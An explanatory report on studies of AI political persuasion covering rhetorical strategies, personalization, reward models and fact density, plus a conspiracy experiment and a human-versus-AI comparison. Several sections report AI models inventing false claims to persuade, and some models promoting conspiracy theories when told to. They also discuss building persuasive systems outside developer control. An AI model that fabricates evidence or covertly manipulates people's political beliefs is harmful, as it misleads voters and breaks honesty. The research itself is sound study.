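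The gain from OpenAI's update was also more than ten times what the researchers achieved when they tried to make GPT-4o more persuasive. Their reward model added 0.27 pp to the August 2024 version in Study 3. Nothing in the study indicates that OpenAI was aiming for persuasion. If it was not, a company can change how persuasive its chatbot is without intending to, and a routine update could do so without anyone testing for it.

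Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change in training caused the difference. OpenAI may have altered the training examples, the way it rewarded good answers, the usual length and style of replies, or several of these. It is also an assumption that only post-training changed, since OpenAI has not published the size of either version.

The study's only other comparison of this kind, between the two chat versions of Qwen1.5-72B, also showed a gap of more than 2 pp. This makes it less likely that the GPT-4o result is a fluke, but two cases are too few to tell how much a typical update adds to a model's persuasiveness, and developers' changes may also reduce it.

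### Who could build a persuasive model?

The results bear on both of AISI's concerns about who could gain from persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a few companies could gain an advantage by keeping the best training methods, rather than the largest models, to themselves, and that extremists or foreign governments could use a reward model to build persuasive AI from small open models.

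The case for the developers' advantage rests mainly on the two versions of GPT-4o. The strongest persuaders in the Levers study were also all commercial models, led by the newer GPT-4o with the reward model, at 12.74 pp. A developer can collect many more conversations than the researchers had, although it does not normally ask users for their opinions before and after a conversation. But the researchers used the persuasive version of GPT-4o as outside customers, and it followed their instructions to change people's minds about politics. A developer would have an advantage over others only if it kept its most persuasive model to itself or refused such requests from everyone else. The study shows that post-training can make a model much more persuasive, but it does not show that any company has reserved such a gain for its own use.

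The evidence that small actors could catch up is the small Llama's rise from about 6 to 9 pp. The experiment tested this directly, using random assignment and an intervention that the researchers controlled. The intervention narrowed the small model's gap with GPT-4.5 in Study 2 from 5.5 to 2.5 pp.

But the persuader that achieved this combined a small model that could run on a laptop with a specially trained GPT-4o, which read the conversation at every turn and judged the small model's 12 drafts. The researchers had trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so OpenAI could in principle have refused the work or withdrawn access. An actor who wanted to escape a company's control would have to train an open model as the judge, and the researchers did not test whether that works equally well. Such an actor would also need new training data, because the researchers have not published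 the raw conversations. Collecting a similar set would mean trying to persuade tens of thousands of people and measuring their opinions before and after, which a government or a well-funded campaign could do far more easily than an individual.

Training on artificial listeners could avoid this expense. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters to persuade another Llama model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The small model became significantly better at persuading this listener, and the improvement carried over to models from other companies, but it remained less persuasive than the leading models. Since all the listeners were language models, the experiment does not show whether the training would help to persuade people.

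The two warnings are compatible. In Study 2, the reward model brought a small open model much closer to the leading commercial ones, but GPT-4.5 was still clearly more persuasive. An actor who only wants to be persuasive can use a commercial model and skip the training. But no company can monitor the use of an open model or switch it off, and for someone planning a covert campaign this may matter more than another 2.5 pp.

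## Rhetorical strategies, personalization and the volume of facts

Anyone who can use a chatbot can tell it which rhetorical strategy to use, and many campaigns already hold voter data they could use to personalize its messages. Neither requires training the model. The Levers study assigned both strategies and personal data at random, so it can measure how much each affects persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each conversation to find out why some strategies worked better than others.

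### Eight instructions

In one-eighth of the conversations with most models, the researchers added only the plain request "Be as persuasive as you can" to the basic task. In the others, they added a paragraph describing one of seven strategies, most of them taken from research on how people persuade each other. The last column of the table shows how far each strategy moved people compared with the plain request, averaged over all rounds of the study.

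| Strategy | What the model should do | Idea behind it | Difference from plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, studies and expert opinions that are probably new to the participant | People revise their views when they learn something relevant | +2.29 pp |
| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | A flexible persuader can use whatever suits the moment | +1.37 pp |
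| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections, as speakers in the UK Parliament do | Many different reasons together can outweigh the counter-arguments | +1.26 pp |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people hold the view | People tend to follow the groups they belong to | +0.04 pp |
| Storytelling | Tell a vivid story about one person and invite the participant's own | A story can win over people who would resist an argument | −0.02 pp |
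| Moral reframing | Find out the participant's moral values and present the position as serving them | People accept arguments more readily in terms of their own values | −0.78 pp |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and listen, and only then argue | People who feel heard are more willing to reconsider | −1.53 pp |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible | Comparison for the others | 0 |

Each difference has a margin of error of just under half a point, so norms and storytelling were about as persuasive as no strategy. The models were 27% more persuasive with the information prompt (10.60 pp) than with the plain request (8.34 pp). Even deep canvassing, the weakest strategy, had an effect of nearly 7 pp.

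The information prompt was the most persuasive in three of the four rounds of conversations. In the first round of Study 1, the debate strategy was slightly ahead, but by less than the margin of error. The two weakest strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were less persuasive than the plain request in every round. For moral reframing, the gap was statistically significant only in Study 3, at 1.82 pp. For deep canvassing, it was significant in the first round of Study 1 and in Study 3, where it was 3.47 pp. In the other two rounds, deep canvassing trailed by about 0.7 pp, which could be due to chance.

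The mixture prompt let the model choose its strategy. It included a description of the information strategy, so the models could have used only that one, yet they persuaded people less than models given the information prompt alone. Either the models chose less effective strategies, or switching between several made them less persuasive.

Some models gained far more from the information prompt than others. In Study 3, it raised GPT-4.5's effect from an average of 10.5 pp under the other seven instructions to 15.5 pp. The increase for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less than 2 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o also gained significantly more than its predecessor, but their supplement gives an extra gain of 1.71 pp with an interval from −0.04 to 3.47, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4.5's extra gain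 in Study 3 is clear, at 3.15 pp (1.35 to 4.94).

### Was it a fair test of the other strategies?

A strategy can also fail because the model does not carry it out. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-4o grade how strongly each strategy appeared in 1,000 of the conversations. On average, the strategy that a model had been asked to use scored highest. But no human graded the same conversations, and the researchers warn that using one AI to evaluate another is somewhat circular.

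The researchers also stress that their results apply to these strategies only as language models used them. Deep canvassing comes from campaigns in which people talked with residents at their doors, for example to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Participants may find sympathy less convincing from a machine than from a visitor. The experiment's format also put deep canvassing at a disadvantage, because participants could leave after two turns, and a model that opens with questions has presented little of its argument by then.

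In the storytelling prompt, the researchers told the model to talk about someone it had recently spoken to online. The model had no such person to describe, so it had to invent one, and participants knew they might be talking to an AI. A human campaigner with a true story might be more persuasive.

With those reservations, the success of the information prompt matters for a long-running dispute in political psychology. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people judge facts by whether they suit their side, so a persuader should appeal to identity and values rather than facts. Other researchers have found that new information moves people of all political leanings in roughly the same direction. The Levers results fit the second view better. Participants who initially disagreed with the position moved further towards it than average, although they also had more room to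 move.

### Does it help to know the participant?

People feared personalized persuasion before chatbots existed, and the fear grew after claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to target voters in the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election. Language models seem to make the technique much cheaper because they can write a different argument for every voter.

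Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested personalization in written messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, published in *PNAS* in 2024. They gave GPT-4 demographic and political data about individual participants and had it write messages tailored to them. In an experiment with 8,587 people, the messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not detectably more persuasive on average than generic ones.

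In the Levers study, the researchers tried three ways of personalizing a conversation:

- In Study 1, they put the participant's starting attitude, and her written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- In Study 2, they fine-tuned models on past conversations, about half of which came with data on the participant. Besides her attitude and explanation, the data covered nine items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in her opinion and how important she found the issue.
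- In Studies 2 and 3, they trained the reward model on the same kinds of data, so that it could choose the draft reply most likely to persuade this particular person.

In each case, the researchers compared conversations in which the system had the data with those in which it did not. Across all methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, an improvement of about 5%. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than a fifth of the gain from the information prompt.

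The average combines eleven comparisons, with estimates from −0.20 to +0.94 pp. AISI describes the effects as consistently below one percentage point, which is true of the estimates, but several of their intervals extend further, in one case to 2.17 pp. The more elaborate methods had no consistent advantage. Giving the reward model the participant's data added about 0.9 pp for the two Llama models, the largest gains in the study. With the commercial models in Study 3, the same method added only 0.35 pp, less than the 0.77 pp from personalization without a reward model. Fine-tuning on personalized conversations added almost nothing unless combined with the reward model.

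The gains may be this small partly because people do not differ much in which arguments move them. In an invented example, half of an audience owns their homes and half rents. An argument about energy bills moves owners by 11 points and tenants by 9, while an argument about clean air moves owners by 8 and tenants by 10. Using the bills argument on everyone moves the audience by an average of 10 points. A persuader who knows who owns a home can give each group its better argument, but this raises the average only to 10.5. Personalization gains a lot only if the best argument for one person is a poor one for another. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that such differences are small.

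Another possible reason would apply only to conversation. Participants explain their views as they talk, so a model given no data about them soon receives much of the same information. The experiment measured the value of having that information in advance, because the comparison group was already getting replies fitted to what each person had said.

### Why another experiment found a larger gain

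The best-known evidence for powerful personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In the study, 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some human and AI opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time.

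This figure can't be compared directly with the 5% gain. Salvi and colleagues compared personalized GPT-4 with human debaters, so their 81% includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people even without personal data. The Levers study compared a model that had personal data with the same model without it. The first result is also measured in odds and the second in points on an attitude scale, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other.

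A real difference may remain, because GPT-4 without personal data did not do significantly better than the human debaters. The debates followed a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion, and the researchers assigned participants a side at random. What participants wrote was therefore a poor guide to what they believed, so personal data may have helped GPT-4 more than it would in a free conversation. The experiment was also much smaller than the Levers study, which draws on tens of thousands of conversations. Its 81% estimate is much less precise, with an interval from 26% to 161%.

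The Levers result is thus the better guide to how much a chatbot gains from a profile when it talks to someone about politics. But the researchers did not give the models personality test results, browsing histories or records of past conversations. They also assigned people to conversations at random, whereas a campaign can use data to decide whom to approach. Choosing the most persuadable voters could be valuable even if tailoring the argument to each of them adds little.

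### Counting facts

To explain the success of the information prompt, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation. A statement about what a heat pump costs would count, for instance, but an appeal to fairness would not. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, about five per persuasive conversation. The count includes both true and false claims.

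The researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the messages. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement about which messages contain more claims. This is good evidence for GPT-4o's ranking of the messages but weaker evidence for its absolute counts, because a counter who always found twice as many claims as the fact-checkers would also achieve a correlation of 1. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o in one round of Study 1, so the check provides little evidence about how well the method works on other models' writing.

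Strategies with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the number of claims and the final attitude for each strategy in each round, then estimated the correlation between the two. It was 0.76 in the preprint (interval 0.05 to 0.99) and 0.77 in the *Science* version (0.09 to 0.99). The study included tens of thousands of people, but the correlation is across only eight strategies. The intervals are wide enough to include both a link close to zero and an almost perfect one.

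The researchers also estimated that each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). A strategy that produces ten claims per conversation should therefore move people by about 1.5 pp more than one that produces five. This interval is much narrower, but the estimate comes from the same eight strategies.

A third analysis covered every combination of model, training, strategy and personalization in the study. The researchers first predicted how many claims each combination would produce, and then tested how well this prediction accounted for participants' final attitudes. In outline, they calculated

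share explained = (*R*² with claims − *R*² baseline) / (*R*² upper bound − *R*² baseline),

where *R*² is the proportion of the variation in final attitudes that a regression accounts for. The baseline regression uses only the participant's starting attitude and the study she took part in. The upper bound adds the best available prediction of how persuasive each combination was. The result was 44% for all combinations and 75% for those with developer-trained models. These percentages describe differences between the versions of the chatbot that people talked to. Most of the differences between individual participants lie outside the calculation altogether.

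### Is it the number of facts that persuades?

Hackenburg and colleagues call information density a key mechanism behind the models' persuasiveness. The experiment directly supports part of this claim. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so the information prompt itself must have caused the extra 2.29 pp, but they did not randomize the number of claims. The prompt also asked the model to cite studies and experts, present information authoritatively, explain difficult ideas with analogies and build a logical case. A conversation that follows these instructions will contain more facts, but it will probably also be longer, sound more expert and contain better arguments, and any of these could be what changes people's minds.

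If only the number of facts mattered, the slope of 0.30 pp per claim should predict the differences in persuasion between strategies. The table shows these predictions for Study 3, relative to the plain request, which produced 4.3 claims per conversation. The information prompt produced 21.8, or 17.5 more, so the predicted gain is 17.5 × 0.30 = 5.2 pp.

| Strategy in Study 3 | Claims per conversation | Predicted difference from plain request | Actual difference |
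|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +5.2 pp | +2.8 pp |
| Debate | 12.8 | +2.5 pp | +1.2 pp |
| Mixture | 12.4 | +2.4 pp | +1.9 pp |
| Norms | 12.0 | +2.3 pp | −0.9 pp |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | +0.8 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −0.6 pp | −3.5 pp |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −0.7 pp | −1.8 pp |

All seven strategies fell short of the prediction, which means the plain request did unusually well for the few facts it produced. The norms strategy is the clearest exception to the rule. It produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain request but persuaded people slightly less. It also produced almost as many as the debate strategy, which was 2 pp more persuasive. For the norms strategy, the researchers told models to use endorsements from respected figures and statistics about local support. Perhaps facts about who supports a policy persuade people less than facts about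 what the policy would do.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and increased the number of claims they made. But it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 pp each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 pp gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better-chosen facts or replies that answered the participant's objections more directly.

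Comparing Study 3's four commercial models under the information prompt helps distinguish the number of facts from their usefulness a little further. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they had learned a lot.

| Model with information prompt | Claims per conversation | "Learned a lot" | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 11 | 72 | 10.4 pp |
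| GPT-4.5 | 22 | 79 | 15.5 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 28 | 80 | 15.4 pp |
| Grok-3 | 35 | 75 | 11.8 pp |

Grok-3 made by far the most claims but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5, and participants who talked to Grok-3 felt they had learned less. Across the eight strategies, how much participants felt they had learned also correlated more closely with persuasion than the number of claims did, at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). The researchers treat this as confirmation that information is what persuades, because the rating does not depend on GPT-4o's count of claims. The correlation is suggestive, but participants gave the rating after the conversation, once they had restated their opinions, so those who had changed their minds may have concluded that they must have learned a lot.

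These exceptions are also a reason not to extend the slope beyond the data. In Study 3, people who talked to a model with the information prompt finished at an average of 74.5 on the 100-point scale. If every further claim added 0.30 pp, a model that made 100 claims instead of 22 would raise the average to 98, which would mean that nearly everyone agreed completely. Long before that, participants would presumably stop reading or reach the top of the scale.

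The returns to additional claims already seem to diminish within the study. A straight line fitted to the eight strategy averages rises by about 0.4 pp per claim in each of the first three rounds, where the averages range from about one to nine claims. In Study 3, where they reach 22, the line rises by 0.26 pp per claim. This is only a hint because the models also changed between rounds, but it is consistent with the shortfall of the information prompt in the first table.

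A direct test would randomize the number of facts while keeping the model, strategy and message length the same. The Levers study did not include such a test. The expert study came closer, with a condition that limited the AI to human speed and message length.

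## Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked all 466,769 claims that GPT-4o had extracted from the conversations in the Levers study. Most were accurate, but the models and instructions that persuaded people best tended to produce more false claims. The researchers call this a potential trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. It may be avoidable if the false claims did not help persuade people.

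### How the researchers checked the claims

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that can search the web to score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The model gave a short justification for each score and linked to its sources. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

The researchers tested this method on the 198 messages in which two professional fact-checkers had already counted the claims. The fact-checkers also scored the accuracy of each message's claims, and the average of their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88).

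The agreement on ordinary messages is probably lower. The researchers chose the 198 messages to spread evenly in accuracy from 0 to 100, whereas most claims in the study scored well above 50. A correlation is usually higher when the cases differ more, because it is easier to tell a very accurate message from a very inaccurate one than to rank two fairly accurate ones. As with the counts, a high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the scores are right on average, so it is safer to rely on comparisons between conditions than on the overall level of accuracy.

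The fact-checkers saw only messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is a more serious limit, because accuracy dropped most in GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. If these two models cited more obscure facts, a web search may have failed to confirm some true claims, and the drop would look larger than it was.

### Where accuracy fell

Across all models and conditions, claims averaged an accuracy score of 77, and 81% counted as accurate. Among the open models with uniform chat training, larger models were reliably more accurate as well as more persuasive. The commercial models did not follow this pattern. In Study 2, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-3.5, released more than two years before GPT-4.5, had an inaccuracy rate about 13 percentage points lower.

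The information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight strategies, reduced accuracy considerably in the two most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 (Study 3) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 2) | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | 82% | 72% |

These percentages don't show that the number of true claims also rose. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, of which roughly 17 were accurate and 11 inaccurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than ten, of which at most about eight were accurate and two inaccurate. The information prompt therefore led to at least twice as many true claims, but also about five times as many false ones.

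The two rows for GPT-4.5 also show how uncertain the absolute figures are. The model was more accurate in Study 3 than in Study 2, by 16 percentage points with the information prompt and 12 with the other prompts, although the two studies took place within about two months and drew on the same bank of issues. The article does not explain this difference, which is about as large as the drop in accuracy that the information prompt caused within each study (14 points in Study 2 and 10 in Study 3). Only comparisons within one study are therefore reliable.

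Training affected accuracy too. The next table sets the change in persuasion beside the change in the share of accurate claims.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp | −12.53 |
| Reward model added to the Llama models | +2.32 pp | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning of the Llama models | +0.26 pp, not significant | +4.89 |

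OpenAI's update to GPT-4o brought the largest gain in persuasion and the largest loss of accuracy. The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, with about one extra false claim in every 45. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made the models more accurate without making them detectably more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the methods that increased persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This fairly describes the information prompt in the strongest models, the reward model in the Llama models and the GPT-4o update. However, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when the researchers held post-training constant. Low accuracy also did not guarantee persuasiveness. Grok-3's accuracy was about as low as that of much smaller models, but only the older GPT-4o was less persuasive among the commercial models in Study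 3.

### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Persuasion and inaccuracy may have risen together because false claims persuade people better than true ones, since a model that invents evidence can make it fit the argument. Alternatively, the false claims may be a by-product of trying to persuade with many facts. A model that has to supply 25 facts in ten minutes may run out of those it can recall reliably and fill the gaps with plausible errors.

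Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because of an experiment in Study 2. They told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. With the fabrication prompt, the share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher and the persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points lower, though the difference in persuasive effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.157).

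This evidence is weaker than it seems because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed what the model wrote. If the model made ten claims in a conversation, an increase of 2.51 percentage points would add one false claim in every four conversations. Even if a false claim were several times as persuasive as a true one, so few of them would shift the average by only a fraction of a point, and the p-value implies a margin of error of about one point either way. The experiment shows that telling this model to lie was not a useful persuasion technique, but it could not have detected a modest advantage of false claims over true ones.

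The researchers also compared all the combinations of model, training, prompt and personalization in the study, using a regression of the form

average change in attitude = *a* + *b* × total claims + *c* × inaccurate claims.

Because the regression holds the total number of claims fixed, *c* measures the change in persuasion when an inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. It is positive if inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones, zero if both persuade equally well, and equal to −*b* if inaccurate claims have no effect. The researchers found no significant positive value for *c* in any of the three studies.

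There is no sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones. A value of *c* near zero would mean that they were equally persuasive, so a model would gain as much from adding false claims as from adding true ones. The regression relies on differences that the researchers did not randomize directly, and conditions with many claims tended to have many false ones, so the effect of making more claims is hard to separate from the effect of making false ones.

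### The most persuasive conversations

The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best model, prompt, training and form of personalization. They trained a statistical model called a random forest to predict attitude change from these features, and predicted each conversation's result with a version of the forest trained without that conversation. They then chose the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those participants' attitudes had actually changed. Picking the most successful group of conversations would have exaggerated the estimate, because a group can come out on top partly by luck. They left out the first round of Study 1 because it used different issues.

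| | Average conversation | 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, all participants | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Persuasive effect, initial opponents | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These figures come from the *Science* version. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, and an effect of 26.5 percentage points among opponents. The differences are too small to matter. The average share of inaccurate claims, 16.0%, is lower than the 19% implied by the overall accuracy rate, perhaps because the 16.0% is averaged over conversations and the 19% over claims. Conversations with many claims tend to be less accurate, and they count for more in an average over claims.

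A typical participant encountered about one false claim and five accurate ones, while a participant in the most persuasive conversations encountered nearly seven false claims and about 16 accurate ones.

The estimate of 15.9 pp is based on only 500 conversations, so its margin of error is probably at least 1.5 pp. It is also barely higher than the Study 3 results for single models given the information prompt, which were 15.5 pp for GPT-4.5 and 15.4 pp for the newer GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving a strong model the right instruction, which anyone with access to such a model can do. The reward model and personal data appear to add little.

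### Can people tell when a claim is false?

In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues again extracted claims automatically and checked them by web search, for human persuaders as well as AI. They compared 13 groups of conversations from the expert study's Studies 1 and 2, each with a different kind of human persuader or AI model. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (*R*² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

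With 13 groups, the difference between 0.89 and 0.75 could easily be partly chance, and groups that made more claims in total generally made a larger number of accurate ones too. Better evidence comes from the participants, who rated after the conversation how far their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so accuracy explained about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

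Accuracy may have made so little difference to persuasion because people are not put off by false claims they cannot recognize. Some errors, such as a slightly outdated figure, may also be too minor to matter to a listener. However, the evidence on accuracy and persuasion is correlational, because the researchers did not randomly insert errors into otherwise identical conversations.

In the expert study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The comparison with humans matters because people who do not hear from a chatbot may hear from a campaigner instead, and political campaigning is often selective or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect of AI persuasion on what people know depends on whether the AI is more or less accurate than the information it replaces. They also conclude that if audiences cannot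 filter out falsehoods, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the models.

### Telling a model to be truthful

Telling a model to be truthful is one of the simplest controls a developer could impose. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in a setting where most of the truth lies on one side. David Rand was a senior author of both this study and the Levers study, but AISI was not involved in this one.

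In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a government plot behind the 9/11 attacks. To take part, they had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. The results are therefore changes in belief from before to after the conversation, not persuasive effects in the sense used for AISI's experiments.

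The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, which also used the ordinary version, the researchers replaced this permission with an instruction to always use accurate and truthful arguments. They had another model with web access check the claims, and counted those that scored below 40 out of 100 as false, a stricter standard for falsehood than the Levers study used.

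| | False claims, arguing for the theory | False claims, arguing against | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | 11.8% | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 22.8% | 4.5% | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard version of GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers told it to. Instructing the model to be truthful cut the increase in belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left it about as good at debunking them.

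In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Part of the reduction came from these conversations, in which belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the first group, but their figures suggest that the two causes mattered about equally. If the model had failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of conversations but otherwise persuaded as well as before, the average increase in belief would have been about 8 points. If it had always promoted the theory but less persuasively, the increase would have been about 7.6 points.

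The third experiment is less conclusive than the difference of two-thirds suggests, because the researchers compared groups recruited for different experiments instead of randomly assigning people to the truthful or the unconstrained version. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average, although age did not reliably predict how much people changed their minds. The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and they label its results exploratory. The comparison between promoting and debunking within the experiment was randomized.

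A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suspicious facts and leaving out their innocent explanations, a practice known as paltering. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third. The Levers study and the expert study both checked claims one by one, which cannot detect paltering, so a conversation could score 100 for accuracy and still leave the participant with a false impression.

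The gap between 11.5 and 5.1 points suggests that the instruction did more than reduce false claims. If false claims had been the only source of the model's extra persuasiveness, its most accurate conversations should have been about equally persuasive with and without the instruction. The instruction may also have led the model to add context, express more doubt or argue less forcefully, but the experiments do not separate these effects from the removal of falsehoods.

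### Differences between newer models

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four newer commercial models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Results varied enormously in the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
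| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it. The other three models complied and made many more false claims, but those that made the most were not the most persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 was at least as persuasive as Gemini 3 Pro while making false claims less than half as often. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of false claims, but it suggests that a model's persuasiveness does not depend mainly on how often it makes them.

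The researchers also tested whether the effect could be reversed. After each conversation that promoted a theory, they told participants that the AI might have misled them and had them talk to a second model that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims participants had just read, which would rarely happen for a voter misled by a chatbot outside an experiment.

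People's willingness to repeat claims in public changed less than their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. It rose by 4 to 9 points after conversations with the three compliant models that promoted the theory, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more cautious about a claim when their reputation is at stake, which would limit how far false claims spread beyond the person who talked to the chatbot.

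### Does persuasion have to cost accuracy?

The evidence is against a fixed trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Among models trained the same way, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. Fine-tuning improved accuracy without measurably reducing persuasiveness, and GPT-4o debunked conspiracy theories about as well after it was instructed to be truthful as before. In the Levers study, accuracy fell when researchers pushed a model to supply many facts or trained a system to persuade without penalizing errors. The reward model learned only to predict changes of opinion, and because people barely noticed false claims, its training would not have taught it to avoid them.

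Honesty may still make a political persuader less persuasive. The most persuasive conversations contained nearly seven inaccurate claims. If each claim adds 0.30 pp, the slope across rhetorical strategies, then deleting all of them without replacement would reduce the effect by about 2 pp, from 15.9 to 13.9, still well above the average of 9.4 pp. This is only an illustration, because the slope may not describe the effect of individual claims. A model that replaced its false claims with true ones might lose no persuasiveness.

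How much persuasiveness a model would lose by staying truthful probably depends on the position. Fact-checks rated 91% of the conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues as false, so a truthful model had little good evidence to offer for them. Most positions in the Levers study are policies, such as a net zero target or a change in public sector pay, with true facts to cite on both sides. A truthful persuader should therefore do better with them than with a conspiracy theory. The Levers study cannot show how much better, because it included an instruction to fabricate but none to use only accurate claims.

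## AI against debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Chatbots would change political campaigning most if they were more persuasive than human campaigners. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of language models with that of ordinary survey workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The study's four experiments ran between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026, with 6,923 participants holding 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments measured political attitudes, and the fourth measured charitable donations. The November 2026 revision also reports a September follow-up on how long the effects lasted.

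### How the live matching worked

As in the Levers study, participants came from Prolific and rated a policy position before and after the conversation. On arrival, the software randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control group, which chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Because human persuaders could not be on call all day, the researchers ran the experiments in fixed four-hour windows, with human and AI persuaders available at the same time. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The two sides strictly alternated, with the same limits of two to ten turns as in the Levers study, and the median conversation lasted seven turns.

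All the persuaders argued for the same ten UK policy positions:

- returning historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles
- abolishing the two-child benefit cap
- allowing more immigration
- keeping the monarchy
- legalizing physician-assisted suicide
- banning social media for under-16s
- backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory
- punishing protesters who block roads, rail or energy sites more severely
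- protecting controversial speech at universities
- raising the state pension age

Each position also included a drawback, such as a possible strain on public services in the one on immigration. Participants could return for up to five conversations, each on a different issue.

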